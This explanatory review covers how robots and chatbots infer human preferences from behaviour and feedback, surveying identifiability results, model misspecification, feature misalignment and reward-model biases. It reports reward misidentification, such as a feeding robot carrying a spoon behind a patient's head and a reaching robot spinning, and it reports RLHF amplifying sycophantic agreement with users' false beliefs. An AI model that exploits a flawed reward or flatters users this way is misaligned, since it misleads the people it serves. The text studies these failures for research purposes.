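| Anti-greedy (−p_g): takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst action | Take the cake away, and prevent everything else they do |

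All of these accounts predict that the person will eat cake tomorrow evening, so watching them eat more cake doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ only in what they imply about how to help. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that a planner and a reward function together contain strictly more information than the behaviour they produce, so nobody can recover both from the behaviour alone.

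### Do simpler explanations help?

Scientists often have many theories that fit the data, and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot can't use the same rule to work out what a person wants, even though it might seem to exclude far-fetched explanations, such as that the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and a reward function fit the person, then applying the planner to the reward function gives π, the person's policy. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But each degenerate pair is little more than π with a few lines added. The greedy pair, for example, has a reward function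 that gives 1 point whenever an action matches π and a planner that picks the action with the most points. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

We can also explain the cake eater's behaviour by reversing the reward function in the sensible account and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. The two changes cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same, but the person now dislikes cake and good health and is bad at avoiding either. This account is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, so preferring the simpler account hardly helps us tell a person's wishes from their opposites.

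Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate pairs still do well if the measure also counts the program's running time. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent planner, which is paired with a reward function of zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complicated excludes all three pairs, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

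One weakness of this argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the cake eater is a single character and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, and a language that didn't would need to have the right answer built in.

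A more serious weakness is that Armstrong and Mindermann treat a difference of "a few lines" of program as negligible. A standard simplicity rule halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the sensible account were the shortest, and a degenerate one needed 20 bits more, the sensible account would start out about a million times as probable. So their proof doesn't by itself show that a robot would prefer a degenerate account. For that, the sensible account has to be a good deal longer than the others, which they argue for but don't prove.

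They argue that calling something a bias involves many detailed judgements that aren't in the behaviour. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about these judgements. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of risky choices disagreed about which answer was rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. These findings are decent evidence that our judgements about rationality are complicated, but weaker evidence about whether wishes and planning are separate parts of whatever produces behaviour in the brain. If they are separate, the shortest program for π might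 well contain both.

The argument also allows planners that no real person has, such as the indifferent planner, which would eat the cake even if it were poisoned and the person wanted to live. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) suggests assuming that people plan in the same way in similar situations. Combined with a preference for simple planners, this assumption excludes some of the odder possibilities, but not a planner that consistently does the opposite of what the person wants. We can exclude that planner only by assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

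### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Most people would readily accept that last assumption, but they can't have learned it from behaviour alone. It is a normative assumption, which *Normative assumptions* defines as one that distinguishes between pairings of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

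The Boltzmann formula is a normative assumption, because it specifies which actions are mistakes and how common they are. The claim that people's stated regrets are accurate is another. If the cake eater says every morning that they wish they hadn't eaten the cake, we naturally take this as evidence that eating it was a lapse. Unless we assume that stated regrets are accurate, the complaint is just more behaviour, and a suitable planner can produce complaints as easily as cake-eating. The assumption is sometimes false, because people lie or say what they think others want to hear.

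Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may be rational and want it, or the advert may have overridden their judgement without changing what they want. The purchase looks the same in both cases. A system that always assumes the first explanation has an incentive to manipulate people into choosing whatever is easiest to supply.

Knowing how a person reached a decision might help us tell which wish lay behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls rather than folds. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. She would make the same call under two exactly opposite reward functions. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated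 the odds from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. But we would still have to know that a variable labelled "cards" really stood for cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs, since behaviour also leaves open what an agent thinks the world is like. The cake eater might be weak-willed, or might believe that the cake is sugar-free. A robot needs to know which to predict what they will do when the recipe changes.

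All of this assumes that a true reward function exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions that too, arguing that people have limited mental resources and values they can't always trade off against each other. If so, a reward function is at best a useful summary of a person, and several summaries might be equally good.

### How wrong can the model of a person be?

In practice, designers choose a behavioural model knowing that it isn't quite right, and a learning program won't necessarily detect the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person takes every action with some positive probability, there is always a reward function under which the maximum-entropy model explains the behaviour perfectly, though it may not be the person's own.

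Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless for each model, assuming unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the learned reward function still ranks all ways of behaving in the right order.

| Assumed model | What stays ambiguous | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best in each state | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | A wrong value of β |
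| Maximal causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann-rational model works with many more kinds of human mistake if the robot only needs to find the best behaviour, not rank the rest. The mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This would cover a careless owner who usually takes the right route. It wouldn't cover the cake eater if they would be better off skipping the cake but eat it on most evenings.

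If the robot is wrong about the person's discount factor, or about the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, it can learn a reward function almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose that number fairly arbitrarily. People may not even have a single discount factor. Many would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for the $110.

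Small changes in the observed behaviour can also reverse the conclusion about what someone wants. Skalse and Abate proved this for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, but their proof relies on people with very weak preferences. With β at 10, someone whose reward for one route is 0.01 higher than for the other picks it 52.5% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 47.5% of the time. A few unusual choices could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such weak preferences may be unlikely and that a designer could exclude them.

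Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also had a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who differs only slightly from the assumed model but whose wishes the robot gets badly wrong. However, hardly anyone is like this person, who is biased towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the data and has practically no bias towards actions right next to them.

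Hong and colleagues then found a condition that excludes such people. Roughly, if a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. The formal condition is called strong log-concavity, and a number c sets how strongly it holds. It gives

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

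where the error in the model is the average difference between its predictions and the person's real behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Improving the model then lowers the limit on how wrong the reward function can be.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated players underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, cared too much about immediate rewards, or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where these people were trying to land steadily improved as its model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated them.

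Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate proved that it can be disastrous. Both results are correct, because Hong and colleagues' condition excludes potential shaping. They require strong log-concavity, which fails if two reward functions predict the same behaviour. In the landing game, the robot had to learn only the position of the landing pad, so it had no kitchen potential to get wrong. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, let the robot consider every reward function.

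This suggests that a robot with a short list of features is less prone to this kind of error, as long as the list contains what matters to the person. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether their condition usually holds, and that their error measure can rate two reward functions as close even when they reward opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warn that a designer who wrongly relied on it might not notice the terrible results.

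A more recent theorem covers people whose mistakes are consistent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a single reward function, close to the person's true one, fits their behaviour in every environment. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from error due to limited data. The assumption holds for someone who has slightly misunderstood the task. It also holds when the value of β is wrong, since that only rescales the reward. But it can fail for people who misjudge risks, because they may seem to want different things in different environments. The theorem also excludes people who never make mistakes, because it uses mistakes to identify the reward.

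### Learning people's biases from data

If every simple model of people is wrong, a robot could try to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A robot that assumes people make only random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. A robot with the wrong theory could do worse. It might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

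Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which predicts what a person will do given a map and a reward function. They tried two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In the first, they gave the program the person's reward functions for 7,000 tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they gave it no reward functions but started its planner as a copy of an optimal one. The program then adjusted the planner and its estimates of the rewards together. The first method assumes that we know what people want in some tasks, and the second assumes that people are close to rational.

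Twelve simulated agents stood in for people and moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some were shortsighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to temptation. Half of the agents also acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to plan, and measured the true reward those plans earned as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average reward earned |
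|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner and adjust it | 86.4% |

So learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues were still not very enthusiastic, because the neural network only plans approximately. For an agent that really was optimal, an exact planning program earned 98.1%, and the network trained on known rewards only 86.9%. They concluded that this loss outweighs the gain from learning biases, but their figures are more mixed. The exact program did very well with most agents without random noise, even biased ones, but earned only 8.7% with an otherwise rational agent that sometimes moved at random. Its average over all 12 agents was 71.9%, well below both learning methods.

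The agents were simulated, and each used the same planner in all 8,000 tasks. Real people have different biases in different tasks, and they improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that even methods that learn what mistakes a person makes usually assume that the person's behaviour doesn't change over time.

Shah and colleagues also ran the second method without starting from an optimal planner, which removes the assumption that people are nearly rational. For the optimal agent, this version predicted 72.4% of actions correctly on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the version that kept the assumption. But it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, since the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other version.

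## What goes wrong when a system attends to the wrong features?

Even a robot with a good model of how people choose can learn the wrong lesson if it represents the situation differently from the person it is watching. Its representation φ may have no feature for the laptop, or may include one for an apple that happened to lie beside the laptop in every demonstration. Bobu and colleagues call both problems representation misalignment. They define what it would mean for a robot's representation to match a person's and treat that match as a goal in its own right, arguing that designers can't expect it to happen by luck.

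### A definition of representation alignment

Bobu and colleagues give the person a representation too, φ_H, alongside the robot's, φ_R. They score how well the two match as follows:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over every situation the robot and the person might face. In each one, the robot observes o_R and the person observes o_H. F is a linear map, a table of weights that approximates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The squared term measures how far these approximations are from the person's actual features, and min_F means that we use the weights that give the smallest error. dim(φ_R) is the number of robot features, and λ is the penalty for each one. Both terms are penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

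Suppose the coffee drinker attends to the tilt of the cup and the laptop feature, and there are only two situations. In the first, the cup is level and 5 centimetres from the laptop, so the laptop feature is 0.25. In the second, the cup is tilted and well clear of the laptop. A robot that records both features can reconstruct the person's features exactly and scores −2λ. If it also records the apple, the reconstruction is no better and the extra penalty lowers the score to −3λ. A robot that records only the tilt gets the laptop feature wrong by 0.25 in the first situation and scores −0.0625 − λ. This robot scores best of the three if λ is above 0.0625, so a designer who sets λ too high will drop the laptop feature even though the person cares about it.

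The formula is based on four requirements. One is that the representation should be complete, meaning it contains everything the person cares about, and the squared term checks this. Another is that it should leave out irrelevant aspects, which is why the formula includes a penalty for each feature.

The third requirement is that F should be learnable from few labelled examples, so it can only form weighted sums. A large neural network might be able to extract the person's features from raw camera images, but it would need many labelled examples, while learning a few weights takes only a few. A robot that records the plain distance to the laptop has all the information it needs, but no weight on that distance will turn it into a feature that stops changing at 30 centimetres.

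Lastly, the representation should be interpretable, so that people can see what the robot is attending to. The formula has no term for this. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work once the third requirement is met, since a robot that can rebuild the person's features can show people examples labelled with them.

Nobody can compute this score for a real person, because that would mean listing every situation and reading φ_H directly. The penalty per feature is also crude, since it is no larger for a badly misleading feature than for a harmless one. The few studies that measured something similar support the general idea. In one that Bobu and colleagues reproduced, using features that a person had taught one at a time led to about a third of the error of using raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy.

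### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Irrelevant or garbled features are hard to detect because a robot can rely on them and still predict people's choices almost perfectly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call it reward misidentification when a learned reward function does well on new test comparisons but a robot that optimises it behaves badly. Their experiments, which used simulated robots and small neural networks, are now dated, but the mistakes are simple enough to follow in detail.

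Tien and colleagues studied tasks in which a robot arm had to reach for a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They knew the true reward function for each task. They trained a robot on it, mixed in varying amounts of random actions to make its behaviour worse, then paired the resulting runs and labelled which run in each pair had the higher true reward. A network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons, and another robot was then trained on the learned reward function alone.

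| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, training successfully produced the behavior that the learned reward function rewarded. That function gave the bad feeder an average score of 277 and the good one 124. Under the true reward function, the bad feeder scored −27 and the good one 129.

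In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller ordinary distance. If positions in front of the mouth count as positive, a spoon 10 centimetres in front is at +10, a spoon at the mouth is at 0, and a spoon 10 centimetres behind is at −10. Nearly all the runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, where moving it closer also makes the number smaller. Behind the mouth, the number keeps falling as the spoon moves away, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head. The test comparisons didn't reveal the mistake because they came from the same kind of runs.

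More comparisons between the same runs wouldn't have revealed it either. The figure 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs 324 runs can form, so the training data probably contained only 324 different runs, with few if any behind the head.

### Coincidences, noise and hidden features

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The network had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below successful ones. But joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network also gave it a small positive weight. Spinning pushed the speed far beyond anything in the training runs, enough for that small weight to outweigh the missed target.

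When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs like joint speed, the reaching robot did far better, and each one they left in made it worse. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant one, the position of the spoon.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built an even simpler example, in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents that walk straight to the goal stop there, so calm water predicts success. But an agent rewarded for calm water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere, even if it never reaches the goal.

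The network learned about the goal in some training runs and about the water in others. In a version with lava, ordinary preference learning scored 8.7 on average over five runs, with a spread of 12.8. Chen and colleagues then chose the most informative runs to compare and sorted them into a single ranking. This raised the average to 17.7 and cut the spread to 2.0, though they describe the statistical evidence across their tasks as not particularly strong.

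Imperfect answers make such mistakes more likely. Tien and colleagues simulated people who gave the wrong answer one time in ten, people who chose by the Boltzmann formula, people who gave less weight to the early part of a run, and people who skipped a pair if both runs were bad. The robots' performance fell sharply, while the learned reward functions' accuracy on test comparisons stayed high. When people chose by the Boltzmann formula or skipped bad pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, so it could not be used to tell which reward function was safe to optimise.

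A missing feature can also distort what the network learns about the remaining ones. In another version of the feeding task, the network couldn't observe the food. A robot trained on the true reward function succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing it. But the preferences depended partly on whether the food had spilled, and the network had to fit them using whatever it could observe, including a joint angle unrelated to spilling. The robot trained on the learned reward function brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. When the network could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. That is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the results seem to depend a good deal on the details of the set-up.

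The network failed on the scratching task even when it had all the relevant information, perfect answers and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the arm touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last touch, and doesn't press too hard. The network never learned this combination from positions and forces, even with more data or more capacity. Adding one feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance. The original inputs were complete in Bobu and colleagues' sense, but this feature was too hard for the network to learn from them.

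### When the person has the simpler picture

A robot can also misjudge what a person wants because its picture of the world is more accurate than the person's. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian standing in a bike lane without knowing it is there. An observer who assumes everyone knows about the lane might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. To save effort, people plan with a simplified picture of a situation, which the paper calls a construal.

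To study this, Rane and colleagues used three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several large blocks that look like obstacles. Most of each block is solid, but some lighter squares, called notches, let people through. In one grid, people can reach the pink goal without using a notch. In the other two, they have to go through one. Someone who prefers pink but hasn't realised that notches are passable will go to pink in the first grid and to yellow in the other two.

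Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the walker knows how the grid works, so it counts two choices of yellow against one of pink. Rane and colleagues' alternative infers the reward function R together with T̃, the walker's picture of which moves are possible:

P(R, T̃ | routes) ∝ P(routes | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

For example, suppose that walkers who think both goals are within reach go to the one they prefer 90% of the time, and that walkers who think only yellow is within reach always go to yellow.

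| Hypothesis | Probability of going to pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't know about notches | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't know about notches | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If the four hypotheses start out equally likely, an observer who considers only the first two assigns a probability of 0.9 to the walker preferring yellow, while one who considers all four assigns a probability of 0.83 to the walker preferring pink. The evidence for pink comes from the first grid. If the pink goal had been behind a notch in all three grids and the walker had gone to yellow each time, the second observer would assign pink a probability of only 0.37.

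In Rane and colleagues' simulations, inferring the reward alone gave a confident wrong answer for this walker, while inferring the reward and the picture together gave the right one. The two methods did about equally well with walkers who understood notches. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, 70% of whom correctly judged that this walker preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% were right. So people can reason about what someone else has failed to notice, though the researchers had told them in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches.

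Ignoring the person's picture can do a lot of damage in principle. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much reward it can cost:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × largest difference between the real and imagined odds

where R_max is the largest reward in the task. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the multiplier on R_max is 90, and if γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. This is a worst case, like Skalse and Abate's result on mistaken odds, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

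A robot could meet Bobu and colleagues' definition and still make this mistake. If it records solid squares and notches as separate features, it can add them to get the walker's single category of "block", and so recover the walker's representation perfectly. But it still gets the preference wrong if it assumes that the walker planned with the two separate features. To avoid this, it has to consider which representation the walker used to plan the route. Rane and colleagues gave their program only two representations to choose between, both written by hand. Someone on a real street could be using any of countless representations, and each one gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour.

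### What reward models for chatbots pick up

Style often misleads the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions in each pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority of judges in 39.4% of cases, where random choice would give 50%. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of cases. Both the reward models and the judges rated lists highly.

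These errors may have started as slight imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The model therefore rewarded features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

Developers have known about the bias towards length for years, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on maths problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer. An older model favoured length, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so heavily that they scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*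 (2026) also reports that standard reward models give longer maths answers lower scores.

All five models in Fein and colleagues' study penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. They also favoured agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise get right, the model scored that answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

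Formatting can also mislead reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks among the features that they may favour. The data used to test reward models can have similar patterns. In a widely used benchmark, *UNMASK* (2026) found that headings helped predict the preferred answer to factual questions, and that opening like a teacher helped predict it for maths questions.

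Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can turn a slight bias towards agreement into a strong one. In an idealised version of the training, the chatbot's final probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(k · reward), where k sets how strongly the training favours high-reward answers. Suppose the chatbot originally agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more reward than correcting the user. After training, it agrees 40% of the time if k is 1 and 83% if k is 3. If corrections earned more reward, the same training would make agreement less common.

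Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each of many questions, they had the models score 64 answers that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of many chatbot answers, agreement with false beliefs became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

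Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to favour the answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this.

### Removing one feature at a time

If designers know which feature is misleading, they can try to remove it. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity over answers with the feature, then over answers without it, and took the difference between the averages as a direction p. They then removed that direction from the model's activity h on every new answer:

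new h = h − (p · h) p

where p has length 1. This reduced the biases about length and doubt while lowering accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. It didn't work for agreement, because the models then agreed less with users who were right as well as with those who were wrong. Agreement isn't simply irrelevant, since a user's suggestion is sometimes the correct answer.

Another approach is to change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, such as extra jargon. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, but it rose slightly for lists and flattery. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties, because two equally good answers of different lengths suggest that length doesn't matter.

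Fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither problem appeared when the model was trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already gets low scores from reward models.

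They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, even if the true reward of every answer is known, because the trained model may produce answers unlike any in the set. The feeding robot's reward function passed its test for much the same reason, as the test runs rarely if ever went behind the patient's head.

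## How can people show a system which features matter to them?

Designers can remove a misleading feature only if they have noticed it. They can instead find out what matters to people before learning any reward function. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with an owner whose wishes change from day to day. On some days the robot should carry the owner's favourite mug low over the table, so that it survives a fall. On others, steam from a hot meal makes it hard for the robot to see, and the mug should stay well above the table. The owner often wants the mug away from the laptop, but may want an espresso right beside the laptop to leave the rest of the table free.

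The reward function differs each time, but it always depends on the height of the mug and its distance from the laptop. A robot that already represents these two features only has to learn how to weigh them, which takes few examples. Several research groups therefore spend human effort on the representation φ first, then learn each person's reward function on top of it. Ordinary preference learning has to find both the features and the weights from the same comparisons, so it can easily mistake a coincidence for a feature, as Tien and colleagues' robots did.

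### Asking which routes are alike

Bobu and colleagues show a person three routes for a robot arm and ask which two are most alike. Two routes should seem alike if they agree on everything that matters to the person, even when the arm moves very differently, and should seem different if they differ in one thing that matters, even when the movements are nearly the same. They use three routes because people are better at comparing similarities than at deciding whether two things are similar enough.

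The encoder turns each route into a short list of numbers, φ(route), which we can picture as a point in space. The distance between two routes is the squared distance between their points:

d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²

Training should place the two routes the person picked close together and the third farther away. The triplet loss measures how far the encoder is from doing this:

loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

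The anchor A and the positive example P are the two similar routes, and the negative example N is the one that differs. The margin α is how much farther N should be from A than P is. Suppose P is 0.5 from A, N is 0.8 from A, and the margin is 1. N is already farther away than P, but only by 0.3, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.7. If P stays where it is, the loss is 0 when N is at least 1.5 from A.

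The person didn't say which of the two similar routes is the anchor, so the program calculates the loss twice, swapping A and P, and adds the results. If N is 1.2 from P, the second loss is 0.3 and the total is 1.0. The margin also rules out a useless encoder that puts every route at the same point. All its distances would be 0, so without a margin its loss would be 0 too. With a margin of 1, its total loss is 2 on every question.

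A similarity answer doesn't reveal which routes are good. An owner who likes the mug low and an owner who likes it high can both say that two low routes are alike, so their answers can train the same encoder. To learn what one of them wants, the robot asks that person to choose between pairs of routes and fits a reward function to φ with the Bradley–Terry model. (Researchers have also used similarity judgements to adjust general-purpose models.)

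### Simulated people and real ones

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world and on a simulated robot arm. Each of the arm's routes consisted of 2,037 numbers giving the positions and orientations of its joints and the objects around it. The simulated people cared about only four features: the cup's height above the table, its tilt, its distance from a laptop and its distance from a person. They answered each similarity question by calculating these features and picking the closest pair. The encoder received only the raw numbers.

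For comparison, one encoder learned to compress and reconstruct routes without human input. Others learned from the same total number of preference answers, given by one simulated person or by groups of 10 or 50. Another was an untrained neural network with random weights. To see what each encoder recorded, the researchers tried to predict the four true features as weighted sums of its output, much like the linear map in the definition of representation alignment. They also fitted reward functions for 20 simulated people and measured how well these predicted new choices.

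With 1,000 answers, the similarity encoder did best on both measures in both settings. Surprisingly, the random network was often better than the encoders trained on preferences. In the grid world, it recorded the true features better than the encoder trained on 50 people's preferences. A random network scrambles its input without giving more weight to any pattern. An encoder trained on people's choices may keep patterns that happened to correlate with those choices and discard something that matters for the next task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a representation with the wrong bias is worse than starting from scratch.

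The similarity encoder needed a lot of answers, though. With only 100 answers, the version that started from scratch did no better than chance on the robot arm. The researchers kept this encoder fixed while learning the reward functions, so later preferences couldn't correct it.

They then recruited ten people, aged 20 to 28 and mostly with technical backgrounds, who answered 100 similarity questions each about the simulated arm. They used all 1,000 answers to train one encoder. Then they gave each person a situation to base their judgments on, such as smoke in the kitchen that meant the robot should stay high above the table, and collected 100 preferences.

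The encoder was about twice as good as a random network at predicting the true features. Reward functions built on it also predicted people's choices better (p = 0.025). When the researchers left out one person's similarity answers and tested the encoder on that person's preferences, the result was almost the same (p = 0.043). So a new user can apparently benefit from other people's answers without answering any similarity questions.

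The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, even though the study was easier than real life. Only two features mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the researchers explained both before the questions began. They admit they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. They also compared the encoder only with a random network, so the study doesn't show that real similarity answers are better training data than real preferences.

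Some participants judged routes differently depending on the on-screen viewing angle. Others found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose one route is low and near the laptop, another is low and far from it, and a third is high and near it. The first route matches the second in height and the third in distance from the laptop, so which pair seems most alike depends on which feature matters more to the person. The answer then partly reflects the person's preferences, which the method was meant to avoid.

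### Teaching one feature at a time

People can avoid these trade-offs by teaching each feature separately. In feature expansive reward learning, which Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced in 2021, a person moves the robot's arm by hand from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the laptop feature, they might start with the robot's hand right above the laptop and pull it away. A neural network then learns to compute a number that falls steadily along the movement. After several such movements, the robot adds the new feature to its list and goes back to learning how much it matters.

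The person knows what the new feature stands for, and doesn't have to decide how it compares with any other. But they have to know what they care about and be able to break it into parts. This is easy enough in the laptop example, but harder for someone who wants the robot's movements to seem calm. The person also has to be in the same room as the robot, whereas anyone with a computer can answer a similarity question.

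Similarity questions train all the features together, so nobody has to name them, but it may be hard to tell afterwards what each number in φ stands for. In the ten-person study, the encoder worked slightly better for people whose preferences involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the encoder had mixed the two.

### Tuning what a camera picks up

The encoders in these simulations took object positions as input, which a real robot usually has to work out from camera images. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) began with a vision encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs. They used people's preferences to adjust only its last layer, which turns each image into a list of 32 numbers.

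In their method, a person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. The program treats the ranking as a similarity judgement, in which the best video is more like the second-best than like the worst:

P(second-best is closer) = exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃))

Here d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the best video to the second-best and the worst. If they are 0.5 and 0.8, the probability is 0.57, and training adjusts the encoder to raise it. Since the rankings depend on what the person prefers, the encoder may leave out features that would matter to someone else.

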